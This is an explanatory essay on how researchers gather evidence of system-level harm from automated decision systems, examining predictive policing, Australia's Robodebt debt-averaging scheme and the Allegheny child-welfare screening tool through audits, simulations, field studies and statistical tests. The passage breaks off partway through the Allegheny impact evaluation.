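# Evidence for system-level AI harm: field studies, models and scenarios

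## What system-level harm is, and the kinds of evidence offered for it

System-level harm arises from the way AI systems, people and institutions interact, and no single output or decision shows it. In the more familiar kind of harm, a program makes an identifiable mistake. If face-recognition software matches the wrong man and police arrest him, for example, someone can check the match against the truth and count the error. With a system-level harm, each output may look reasonable at the time, and the damage appears only over months of use or across a whole city or market.

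Predictive policing is one example. The software uses a police department's crime records to forecast where the next crimes will happen, and commanders send patrols there. But police record more crime where they spend more time. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), written by the statistician Kristian Lum for the human rights data group HRDAG, describes a feedback loop that can result. Patrols find offences in the forecast area, those offences enter the records, and the next forecast picks out the same area again. No forecast is wrong by the standard of the records, and the officers who follow it do find crime. Yet the department may police a few neighbourhoods ever more heavily while similar offences elsewhere go unrecorded.

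Safety engineers know the general problem well. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Parts that all work as designed can still harm people in combination, so testing each part separately can't show that the whole system is safe.

### Why a harm can stay out of sight

Sometimes nobody measures the harm. For *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for checking AI systems against ethical principles. About 57 per cent assessed the model and 43 per cent its output (a measure could count under both), while only a quarter assessed how users and outputs interact. The count covers academic proposals, not what companies and agencies record. In other cases records exist, but their owner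 doesn't release them. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, filed more than 100 public records requests to learn what police did with forecasts from PredPol, a widely used program. Eleven agencies supplied at least some of the necessary data. Access helps in these cases, whether it comes through an audit, a records law or a researcher observing on site.

A different set of methods fails to detect small harms spread across many people. Suppose a system costs each person an average of £2 a year, while other factors make people's yearly outcomes vary with a standard deviation of £100. Hardly anyone would notice, and an interviewer who spoke to thirty of them would probably hear nothing about it. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the loss by comparing two groups, a common rule of thumb requires about 40,000 people in each group (16 × (100/2)²). Over ten million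 people, the loss would still come to £20 million a year. Operation Impact, a New York campaign of intensified policing in crime hot spots, is a less tidy real example. Research cited by The Markup found that it lowered the school performance of Black boys from those neighbourhoods, an effect that would not appear in the record of any one police stop.

More data does not help when the counterfactual, what would have happened without the system, is unknown. The Markup found that PredPol's targeting mirrored existing patterns of disproportionate arrests. The program might have made the disparity worse, or it might have changed nothing because commanders would have sent officers to those streets anyway. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires a comparison, such as a randomised trial or a similar city that never bought the software.

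Some harms depend on capabilities or adoption that do not yet exist. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the example of nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. If AI let a rival track submarines and missiles much more closely, even a state that did not want war could feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that it remains to be seen how plausible this is. Interviews and archives can test the assumptions behind the example, but working out what would follow from them still requires a model, a simulation or a scenario.

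A harm can stay hidden for several of these reasons at once, and addressing one does little to address the others. For example, better auditing will not produce records of a crisis that has not happened, and a scenario is a poor substitute for records that a police department holds but will not release.

### Six kinds of evidence

Ethnographers spend long periods where people use a system, watching and interviewing them. In a case study, researchers reconstruct one episode in detail from documents, testimony and records. Auditors systematically test a system's inputs, outputs or outcomes against a stated standard. Where researchers control who gets the system and when, they can run an experiment to estimate what would have happened without it. Economic modellers write equations for technology, preferences and incentives, and derive what follows from them. In a simulation, many agents interact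 on a computer under rules the researcher sets. A narrative scenario describes step by step how events could unfold.

People offer evidence of system-level harm for five kinds of claim: that a harm exists, how common it is, how it comes about, what caused it in a given instance, and what will happen. The third and fourth are easy to confuse. An explanation of how a harm comes about describes a mechanism, the chain of steps by which a cause produces an effect. Showing that predictive policing could cause harm through such a mechanism does not show that it did so in Oakland or Los Angeles. Researchers have studied predictive policing in enough ways to illustrate the differences.

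Fieldwork in Delhi helps show whether system-level harm exists and how it arises. The Polis Project's *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal* reports that police there described people in poor areas as always fighting with each other and calling for the police to intervene. Call takers with such preconceptions can put calls from slums in the wrong category, which feeds faulty data into the hotspot map. An analyst with the full call database would miss this error, because the database holds only the category the call taker chose. Measuring how often this happens requires another method.

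The Markup's audit comes closer to measuring how common a problem is. Its reporters analysed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 American cities and counties, from files left on an unsecured server. In 20 of the 38, most White residents lived in census areas that the software targeted less than the median or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in four jurisdictions and Latino residents in seven. The forecasts don't show where police patrolled, and almost no department would disclose how its officers responded to them. In the 11 that provided arrest data, arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. The audit therefore establishes a widespread pattern of targeting, but not how much harm to residents followed.

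The feedback loop itself rests mainly on a simulation that Lum published with William Isaac in 2016. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's records of drug crime. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, write its rule as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where λₙ(t) is the forecast rate of crime in map cell n at time t, μₙ is the cell's baseline rate, and the sum runs over every earlier crime that police recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each record raises the forecast by θω at once, and the increase then fades at rate ω. Over all later time one record adds θ expected crimes. If a patrol produces extra records, the forecast rises, and the next patrol goes to the same place.

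To estimate drug use without relying on police data, Lum and Isaac built a synthetic population of Oakland. According to an account from the American Mathematical Society, they used census data to create artificial residents, each with an age, sex, race, income and home. They then used a national health survey to estimate each resident's chance of having used illegal drugs in the past year. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but the algorithm would have sent police almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods.

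The comparison assumes that people take drugs at home, and critics objected that they do not always do so. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum defends the assumption as a reasonable proxy and adds that the loop does not depend on it, because police need only find additional crime where the algorithm sends them. That is right, but the simulation shows only that the loop follows from certain rules, not that it has happened in any city.

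Brantingham and his co-authors had evidence about cause from a randomised experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Officers received a daily map with 20 boxes to patrol. A random draw decided whether the algorithm or a human analyst chose the boxes, and the officers did not know which. The racial and ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ detectably between algorithm days and analyst days (p = 0.70, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 70 per cent of the time). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, which Brantingham and colleagues attributed to the higher crime rate in the places the algorithm picked.

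This is the strongest design of the four, but it answers a narrower question than its title suggests. The study compared the algorithm with analysts' maps, so if those maps were biased, an equally biased algorithm would pass. The paper states that the study could not determine whether the arrests were biased to begin with. The algorithm used reports of burglary and car theft, mostly from the public, whereas Lum and Isaac used drug crimes. A slow feedback loop would also be hard to detect by switching maps from day to day, since both maps presumably drew on the same division's records and any drift in those records would affect both. The Markup adds that the researchers behind the study were PredPol's founders.

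None of this is a forecast. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to the conditions they tested, and write that pessimism may be warranted if a department uses data on arrests or discretionary offences instead. Anyone applying a finding more widely would have to argue for its external validity, meaning that it holds outside the place, time or model where researchers obtained it.

### Two research traditions

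Researchers who rely on fieldwork, case studies and audits mostly call their work sociotechnical, meaning that they study a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. Chen and Metcalf's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* traces the word to a British coal mine after the Second World War. The owner had brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontented miners slowed down and the gains disappeared. By watching and interviewing the miners, researchers from the Tavistock Institute found a problem that inspecting the machinery alone would not have revealed. The old method had relied on small, stable teams, each paid by the weight of coal it dug, and the machines had broken up the teams and ended the pride that went with them.

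Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, used the same idea to criticize their own field, fair machine learning. Programmers use abstraction, which means treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. Fairness researchers had drawn the box around the model. For example, the designers of a score that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court may guarantee that racial disparity stays below some percentage if the court applies their thresholds. But judges follow the score only some of the time, and if they depart from it more readily for some defendants than for others, the guarantee may not hold. Judges may also see their own role differently once they have the scores. Because such effects vary with the setting, Selbst and colleagues argue for studying them where the system is used.

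Some researchers prefer fieldwork partly because they think numbers leave things out. Mona Sloane and Emanuel Moss, quoted in Experientia's *AI's social sciences deficit*, call it misguided to frame social issues only in quantitative terms, for study in laboratories or thought experiments. The preference also reflects a concern about priorities. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing in technical safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. They argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both present and future dangers. However, *Key points for an ethnography of AI* (2024), a commentary by anthropologists, warns that findings may become distorted when researchers borrow ethnography's methods without its ways of engaging with a field site.

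Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify a different gap, in how analysts had sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either a malicious user or a system that misbehaved. Structural risk arises because AI changes incentives and institutions, and it requires no accident or malicious user. To test for it, Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose imagining one person acting differently. If the danger stays about the same, its source is the situation, just as an avalanche depends more on the steepness of the slope than on whatever set it off. A claim about the incentives of every competitor at once cannot be tested at a single field site, and many of the harms have not happened yet, so researchers in this tradition use economic models, simulations and scenarios. They include proponents of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which holds that humans lose influence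 over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each.

The most concrete evidence in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article is a small case study. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was both an accident and a product of incentives. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* accepts that these categories overlap, and that defining structural risk by the importance of structural causes would leave its boundaries vague.

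AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, has sharply criticised forward-looking work. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that treating speculative disasters as calculable draws attention and money away from the harm AI does today. They point out that probabilities of unprecedented events come from polling experts, not from observed frequencies. They mainly criticise the literature on superintelligence and human extinction, and say they take long-term risks seriously and are open to borrowing forecasting methods.

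The point about probabilities is sound, and it applies to structural scenarios too. The evidence for diversion is weaker. Loi and colleagues report that one funder, Open Philanthropy, directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment, but they do not report that the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. They also offer their own structural narrative scenario, in which human rights violations lead to democratic erosion, then to failed coordination, and finally to an inability to address existential threats.

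The usual argument for not waiting for field evidence is that it arrives after the harm. An ethnographer needs a system in use, and by then an institution may have reorganized around it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also argue for starting early, because norms and institutions take a long time to create and are better debated in a time of relative calm. The argument is strong for harms that are hard to reverse, but weaker where old fieldwork can inform a forecast about a new machine. Selbst and colleagues cite a study of two hospitals in which newly installed CT scanners became a resource in an existing power struggle between radiologists and technicians. They consider such effects well enough documented for designers to be warned in advance.

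In practice, the groups differ in emphasis. For example, Lum and Isaac, whose work is on present-day bias, ran a simulation, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask for more historians and social scientists. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge past conflict between the groups but find that the outcomes they want overlap significantly. The disagreement matters most when someone has to act on incomplete evidence, as legislators do when they decide how much proof a new rule requires.

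For any claim of system-level harm, whatever the method behind it, a reader can ask what the researchers claimed, what they observed, what they assumed, which rival explanations they did not rule out, and what would have shown them wrong. In predictive policing, the claim is that the software keeps sending officers back to neighbourhoods they already over-police. Researchers have observed forecasts and some arrests, but they have assumed that officers follow the forecasts and that whatever officers find goes back into the data. One rival explanation is that the targeted places have more of the crimes that victims report. The claim would be weakened if a department followed the forecasts for years and its records drifted no further from an independent measure of crime, such as a survey of victims, than the records of departments without the software. That test requires records of how officers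 responded to each forecast, and The Markup asked for them and got almost none.

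## Australia's Robodebt scheme: evidence from complaints, courts and a public inquiry

Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) was a public inquiry into Robodebt, a government scheme that wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients of owing money between 2015 and 2019. The inquiry had legal power to compel evidence, and it obtained the kind of internal records that police departments mostly withheld from The Markup. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents. The inquiry's overview of its findings appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

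Robodebt was simple automation, not machine learning. A program compared two sets of records, did some division and applied fixed rules. Anyone with the rules and records could have worked out its results by hand.

### How averaging created false debts

In Australia a person's benefit depends on what they earn each fortnight. Recipients declared those earnings to Centrelink, the welfare service of the Department of Human Services. The tax office held the totals employers reported, often as one figure for the year. When the two did not match, the program sent the recipient a letter asking them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the program spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often all 26 fortnights of the year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and treated any excess payment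 as a debt.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and draws a benefit of A$500 in each of the other 13. They declare everything correctly and owe nothing. Their income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns them A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150 (an illustrative rule), each payment now looks too large by

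0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425

and over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,525. A 10 per cent "recovery fee", which the program often added automatically, would bring it to A$6,077.50.

People who answered the letter honestly could still be given a debt they did not owe. Richard Glenn, then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies, describes one such case in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Mr S, a casual security guard, said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. He confirmed the annual income figure because it was correct, and was given a debt of A$3,777.43. When he later gave more detail about his earnings, the department reduced the debt to zero.

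According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Professor Whiteford analysed departmental data and found that almost nobody with earnings had the completely stable income that averaging assumed. This doesn't show how large the errors were, since small variations in pay produce small errors, and Glenn notes that averaging left some people better off.

The department had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and its staff investigated the roughly 20,000 that looked most serious. They could require employers to supply details. Under Robodebt, the department planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17 and left recipients to find the evidence. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* describes this as a shift in how the department found facts and in the quality of information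 it was willing to base decisions on.

### The evidence, and what officials did with it

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that income averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By March they had removed any mention of averaging from the Cabinet proposal and had written instead that the way of assessing income would not change, a statement the Royal Commission later found to be false.

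The harm became visible after September 2016, when the department expanded the scheme from a trial of about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week. The Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about the scheme between November and January. The department had sent debt notices under it to 126,571 people during 2016. That is roughly one complaint for every 525 people with a notice, though the periods don't quite match, so the complaints were a very poor guide to the number harmed. They were much more useful for showing how the harm arose. In five cases that Glenn lists, debts totalling A$16,211 fell to A$1,210 on reassessment. People with badly wrong debts had the most reason to complain, so other debts could not be assumed to be wrong by as much.

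In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, explained the problem with averaging in a letter to the minister. The department's own figures for 27 January 2017 showed that 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The department improved the letters and the website but kept averaging, and the government attacked its critics in the media.

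Glenn published his report that April. He criticised the confusing letters and the burden of finding old payslips, but he was satisfied that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS". With that qualification, the finding gave little assurance, because the program averaged income when it lacked fortnightly information. He also objected to critics calling 20 per cent an error rate. It was roughly the share of cases in which the person explained the discrepancy and no debt followed, and that share had been similar under the old manual process. But the figure would miss false debts against people who never replied. The manual process had also selected the most suspicious discrepancies, so a similar percentage was weak evidence of similar accuracy.

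Glenn pointed out that the department had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low. He suggested that it test a sizeable sample, including people who had not responded to the first letter.

Officials misled Glenn about whether the scheme was legal. They first gave his office a new in-house opinion that supported averaging "as a last resort", and withheld the 2014 advice. When he pressed them, they supplied that advice but falsely said the department had since changed the process. Glenn left the legal question out of his report, and from then on ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made the same finding against a second official, who had misled Social Services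 staff as they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and cleared four others. An audit can therefore itself cause harm if the audited body chooses what the auditor sees. As late as April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the 2017 recommendations, after the department had dissuaded him from mentioning legality.

Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, and some of its members ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, which made this easier because people with the same problem could not look up earlier rulings. In August 2018 an outside law firm also advised that averaging was not permissible, but officials left the advice in draft.

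The department tried to end the first court challenge in the same way, by recalculating the debt of a woman named Masterton to nil in 2019. But it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September that averages could not establish a debt without evidence of a consistent fortnightly income. Deanna Amato's case was already under way. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, includes her testimony that she had worked full-time for half the financial year and claimed a student benefit only in the other half. The government settled with her in November 2019, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

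In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel a further A$1.751 billion in debts. *New robodebt class action settlement*, from Services Australia, reports that a first class action led to payments of about A$112 million in 2022. The Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 of the estimated 450,000 people affected had registered for a share. The judge thanked two women whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The earlier settlement had not taken account of what the Royal Commission later uncovered, including officials' attempts to mislead investigators, so the inquiry's evidence directly affected compensation.

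### What the case study could and could not establish

With both the internal memos and the recipients' accounts, the Royal Commission could trace how a savings target led to demands for money, despite legal advice that officials set aside. The evidence also showed that a rushed and faulty website was not the whole explanation. The system did sometimes delete income that people had declared, or count earnings twice when an employer's name did not match, but Mr S's debt required no malfunction. Political scientists have formal tests for weighing such clues within a single case, though here the arithmetic behind the debt largely settles the question.

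The department's earlier practice provides a rough counterfactual. It had matched the same kind of data under the same law, but had sent staff to check before raising a debt. The comparison is imperfect because Robodebt also reached further back in time and included less suspicious cases.

The inquiry did not establish how many of the debts were wrong, or by how much. Refunds went to everyone whose debt was based wholly or partly on averaging, including people who may have owed something. A study of one scheme also can't show how common such failures are in other agencies or countries.

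Critics of case studies would add that researchers choose their cases because they went wrong. Robodebt has an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm, which reproduces news reports such as The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017). An automated benefit check that works properly is unlikely to get an entry. Suppose that 100 agencies automate such a check, all under pressure to save money, and two fail badly. An investigator who studies the two failures will find that pressure in both and may conclude that it caused them, although the other 98 were under the same pressure. Ignored legal warnings raise the same difficulty, because nobody knows how often officials override one and nothing bad follows.

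I think this is decisive against any estimate of frequency from Robodebt, and it weakens general lessons about which institutions are most at risk.

Choosing Robodebt because it became a scandal weakens the claim about mechanism much less than it weakens any claim about how common such failures are. Averaging misstates uneven earnings regardless of why a researcher studies the case, and the lawyers gave their warning in 2014, before the scandal. Estimating how common such failures are would require listing automated schemes first, then sampling them without regard to their outcomes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body could examine schemes that nobody has complained about.

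### Turning scattered reports into a statistical test

Complaints also have a selection problem, since only some of the people harmed will complain. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to learn from them anyway. It uses databases in which individuals report their own experience of a particular system, rather than catalogues of notable accidents. To detect whether a group suffers disproportionate harm, the method checks whether that group files more than its share of the reports.

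The operator of the database lists the groups, which may overlap, calculates each group's share, μ⁰, of everyone who dealt with the system, and picks a multiple, β. The null hypothesis for each group is that its share of reports, μ, is below βμ⁰. With β = 2, for example, the operator is looking for groups whose share of reports is more than twice their share of the people who dealt with the system.

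In one version of the test, each group has a running score that behaves like a gambler's money staked against the null hypothesis. The score starts at 1, and every new report multiplies it by

1 + λ(x − βμ⁰)

where x is 1 if the person reporting belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, which the algorithm adjusts as reports come in. If the null hypothesis is true, the score has no tendency to grow. The operator flags the group once its score reaches the number of groups divided by the acceptable chance of any false alarm. With 29 groups and a 10 per cent chance, that threshold is 290. The guarantee holds however often the operator looks, so there is no need to wait for a fixed number of reports.

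In a hypothetical case, casual workers make up 10 per cent of the people who received Robodebt letters but 40 per cent of those who complained. With β = 1.5 and λ fixed at 1, each complaint from a casual worker would multiply the score by 1.85, and each complaint from anyone else would multiply it by 0.85. The score would typically pass 290 after about 40 complaints.

A group may file many reports because it suffers more harm or because it reports more readily. Dai and colleagues separate the two as follows:

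μ/μ⁰ = (relative risk) × (relative reporting)

Relative risk is a group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harmful event, divided by the average number. If a group files reports at β times the average rate or more, and its relative reporting is at most b, then its relative risk is at least β/b. For example, a group that files reports at 1.75 times the average rate, with relative reporting of at most 1.25, suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

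Dai and colleagues tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They ran the betting test on the reports in the order they arrived, with β = 2, and it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were most affected. However, the researchers knew in advance to look at myocarditis, while someone at the time would have needed doctors' case studies to suggest looking at it.

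Their second trial used 2019 mortgage decisions at three large lenders, from data in which The Markup had found racial disparities. Harm meant rejecting an applicant whose debts were low relative to income. No real reports existed, so the researchers simulated who would complain. With β = 1.2, the betting test needed between 403 and 638 reports on average, depending on the reporting pattern, and the first group it flagged had a true relative risk of about 1.7. Smaller margins took far longer to detect, with an average of more than 16,000 reports at β = 1.8 under the most informative pattern of complaints.

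Uneven reporting could also distort the test's results. In one simulation, the applicants who complained most were those with poor finances, whose rejections did not count as harm. A faster variant of the test, with β = 1.6, then raised its first alarm after 271 reports on average, for groups whose true risk was only 5 per cent above the overall rate.

The opposite error, missing real harm, would have been more worrying in Robodebt. If a group suffers twice the average harm but reports it half as readily, it files its expected share of complaints and the test finds nothing. Some recipients never received the first letter because it went to an old address, and others could not tell from the notice how the department had calculated the debt. These people may pay without complaining. The test would also miss harm that fell equally on every group, or on a group not identified in the records,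 such as people with irregular shifts. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that reports alone cannot show how readily each group reports. A random check of debts, including those of people who never complained, could measure this, and Glenn had suggested much the same check in April 2017.

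## The Allegheny child-welfare screening tool: ethnography, audits and statistical studies of one system

Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given child-abuse hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a risk score to help them decide which families to investigate. Unlike Robodebt, whose arithmetic anyone could check by hand, the tool predicts from statistical patterns in past cases. If a family scores high and nothing bad follows, that does not prove the score wrong, because the score only expresses a probability. Staff still use the tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The county has also let outsiders watch its staff and analyse its records, so researchers have studied the tool in several different ways.

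### What the score predicts

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse. It lets the county decide whether to investigate reports of neglect, truancy or drug use by parents, and the tool is meant for these reports. A screener takes the call, looks up the family in county databases, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision.

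The first version of the tool, which the county used until November 2018, contained two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The tool converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 by rank, with 20 the highest risk. Staff saw one number per family, the highest score that any child received from either model. If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a mandatory investigation, though a supervisor could override the label.

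Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, list the records used by the first version of the tool: demographic data, earlier contact with child welfare, criminal history, use of public mental-health and addiction services, and use of public assistance. The second version dropped the public-assistance records and added birth records.

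The county's web page describes the score as an estimate of the chance that a child will experience harm. Whether the score measures that is a question of construct validity. In a 2024 document, Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the predicted event more exactly, as safety problems so serious that a judge orders the child's removal from home. Requiring a judge's order gives some protection against the model just predicting the agency's own habits. But a family that the agency never visits is unlikely to reach a judge, so the data contain little about danger in such families. *AI Mismatches* (2025) identifies another mismatch, which is that the model's predictions cover two years, while hotline staff concentrate on whether the child is safe now.

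### Whose lives the records cover

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks did fieldwork in the county for *Automating Inequality* (2018). She argued that a tool built on public-service records exposes poor families to more scrutiny. The county's databases include parents who use a public clinic but not those who pay a private therapist, so seeking public help can raise a family's score.

Eubanks spoke to parents as well as staff, and her method was suited to studying how the system treats people who depend on it. It could not show how many families the county investigated because of such records. It also could not isolate the tool's contribution, because staff could already look up much of the same information before 2016. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services had invited her into the agency, and in January 2018 it published a reply accusing her of numerous inaccuracies.

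Gerchick and colleagues (2023) audited the tool's design in *The Devil is in the Details*. *Incident 502*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, attributes the analysis to the American Civil Liberties Union and lists two findings, that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and that households with disabled residents received higher scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) summarises the wider argument about the tool's use of public-programme data. The tool's creators can defend using the data because it may improve accuracy, but putting accuracy ahead of concern about the extra scrutiny of poor families is a value judgement, and other people might reasonably make a different one. The paper also says the tool was reportedly under legal scrutiny over its use of disability information.

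The rule that the highest-scoring child sets the family's score is also a design choice. Cheng and colleagues report that between August 2016 and May 2018, 29.3 per cent of children in the reports that staff could choose whether to investigate had a foster-care score of 18 or more. If every child had that chance, whatever their siblings scored, a family with three children would have a

1 − 0.707³ = 65 per cent

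chance that at least one of them triggered the mandatory label. Siblings share their parents' records, so their scores tend to rise and fall together and the real figure is probably lower. Even so, large families are more likely to get the label than they would be if the tool used an average. An auditor can tell this from the rule itself, without watching any worker use a score. What workers then do with the score has to come from somewhere else.

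### What staff did when the score was wrong

A software fault provided some of that evidence. From the launch until late 2017, database queries sometimes returned zeros in place of a family's real history, and the tool displayed a score based on them. Most displayed scores were still correct or close. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with the decisions staff made. Researchers could not ethically have created these conditions on purpose, because it would have meant giving wrong scores to child-abuse hotline staff.

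Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch. Staff took notice of the tool but did not simply obey it. Among families whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the proportion investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent, while the overall rate stayed at around 45 per cent. When the screen displayed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of families whose correct score was higher and around 30 per cent of the others. Of those investigated, more than half of the families whose displayed scores were too low were accepted for services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

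Staff were much worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66 per cent of all families displayed with the mandatory label, and 57 per cent of those given it by mistake.

"Wrong" here means different from the score the model would have produced with the right inputs. The analysis could not detect cases where a correctly calculated score itself exaggerated the danger to a child. The records also did not show how staff noticed the errors, though De-Arteaga and her co-authors suspected that staff were looking up the family history themselves.

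In July 2021, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). They found that staff checked scores against what callers told them and what they knew about the family. In one case, a worker judged that a score was high mainly because it counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, staff decided to investigate despite a low score because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative, whom the tool could not take into account.

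Some high scores seemed to result from parents repeatedly reporting each other during a dispute. Repeated reports can raise the score even if none of them is true. The software fault could not have revealed this problem, because the model was working as designed in these cases.

The visits also showed that most staff knew very little about how the tool worked, even after years of daily use, which no record of decisions would contain. Its designers and administrators had deliberately told them little because they feared staff would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. So staff bet informally on what the next score would be, and sometimes ran a case twice, with and without one relative, to see how much that person affected the score.

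The study covered thirteen people in one office, so it can't establish how common any of this is. The researchers heard 32 calls, of which only seven led to a recommendation using the tool. Staff believed that their overrides were sensible, but someone who wrongly dismisses a report may never learn of the mistake. The visits also took place more than three years after the software fault ended, when the county was using the tool's second version. The findings make it plausible that staff caught the earlier errors by checking the files, but they don't prove it.

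### Racial disparity with and without the workers

Cheng and her co-authors, several of whom also worked on the observational study, estimated what would have happened if the tool alone had decided which families to investigate. They used records of 24,250 referrals between August 2016 and May 2018, and assumed that the county would have investigated every family with a score of 15 or more. Under that rule, it would have investigated 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of White children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers, who had the tool but could disagree with it, investigated 61.8 and 52.8 per cent, a gap of 9 points.

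The cut-off of 15 produces nearly the largest gap of any tested, but the workers' gap was smaller than the one produced by every cut-off from 10 upwards. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the research group's summary of the paper, suggests one reason. One worker disregarded a parent's prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the present. Ignoring old convictions will narrow the racial gap if Black parents have more of them on file, whether or not the workers are thinking about race.

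The tool was better than the workers at predicting the events it was built to predict. This is weaker evidence in its favour than it seems, because the workers were trying to judge something else and their decisions affected the outcomes. For example, an investigation makes a child more likely to enter foster care. If the tool recommended investigating a family and the workers declined, nobody can observe what an investigation would have found.

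The county has always maintained that the tool supports staff and does not replace them, and Cheng and colleagues considered their results consistent with what the county had told Eubanks. Their comparison is most useful as a warning to any agency thinking of removing staff to save money. It does not show whether families were better off than before 2016. In the same paper, the gap before the tool was 11.3 points, so by that measure it had narrowed by only about two points.

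### Whether children were safer

The county commissioned its own evaluations. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action, and a decision to dismiss as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. According to Cheng and colleagues, accuracy improved for the children investigated and may have fallen slightly for those dismissed. The racial gap in investigations narrowed, but the racial gap in accuracy may have widened.

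A second evaluation compared about 31,000 children from before the launch with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. As Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) explains, the evaluators used abuse reports as a comparison group, because the county had to investigate those regardless and the tool had no part in the decision. The logic is

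effect of the tool = change in discretionary reports − change in abuse reports

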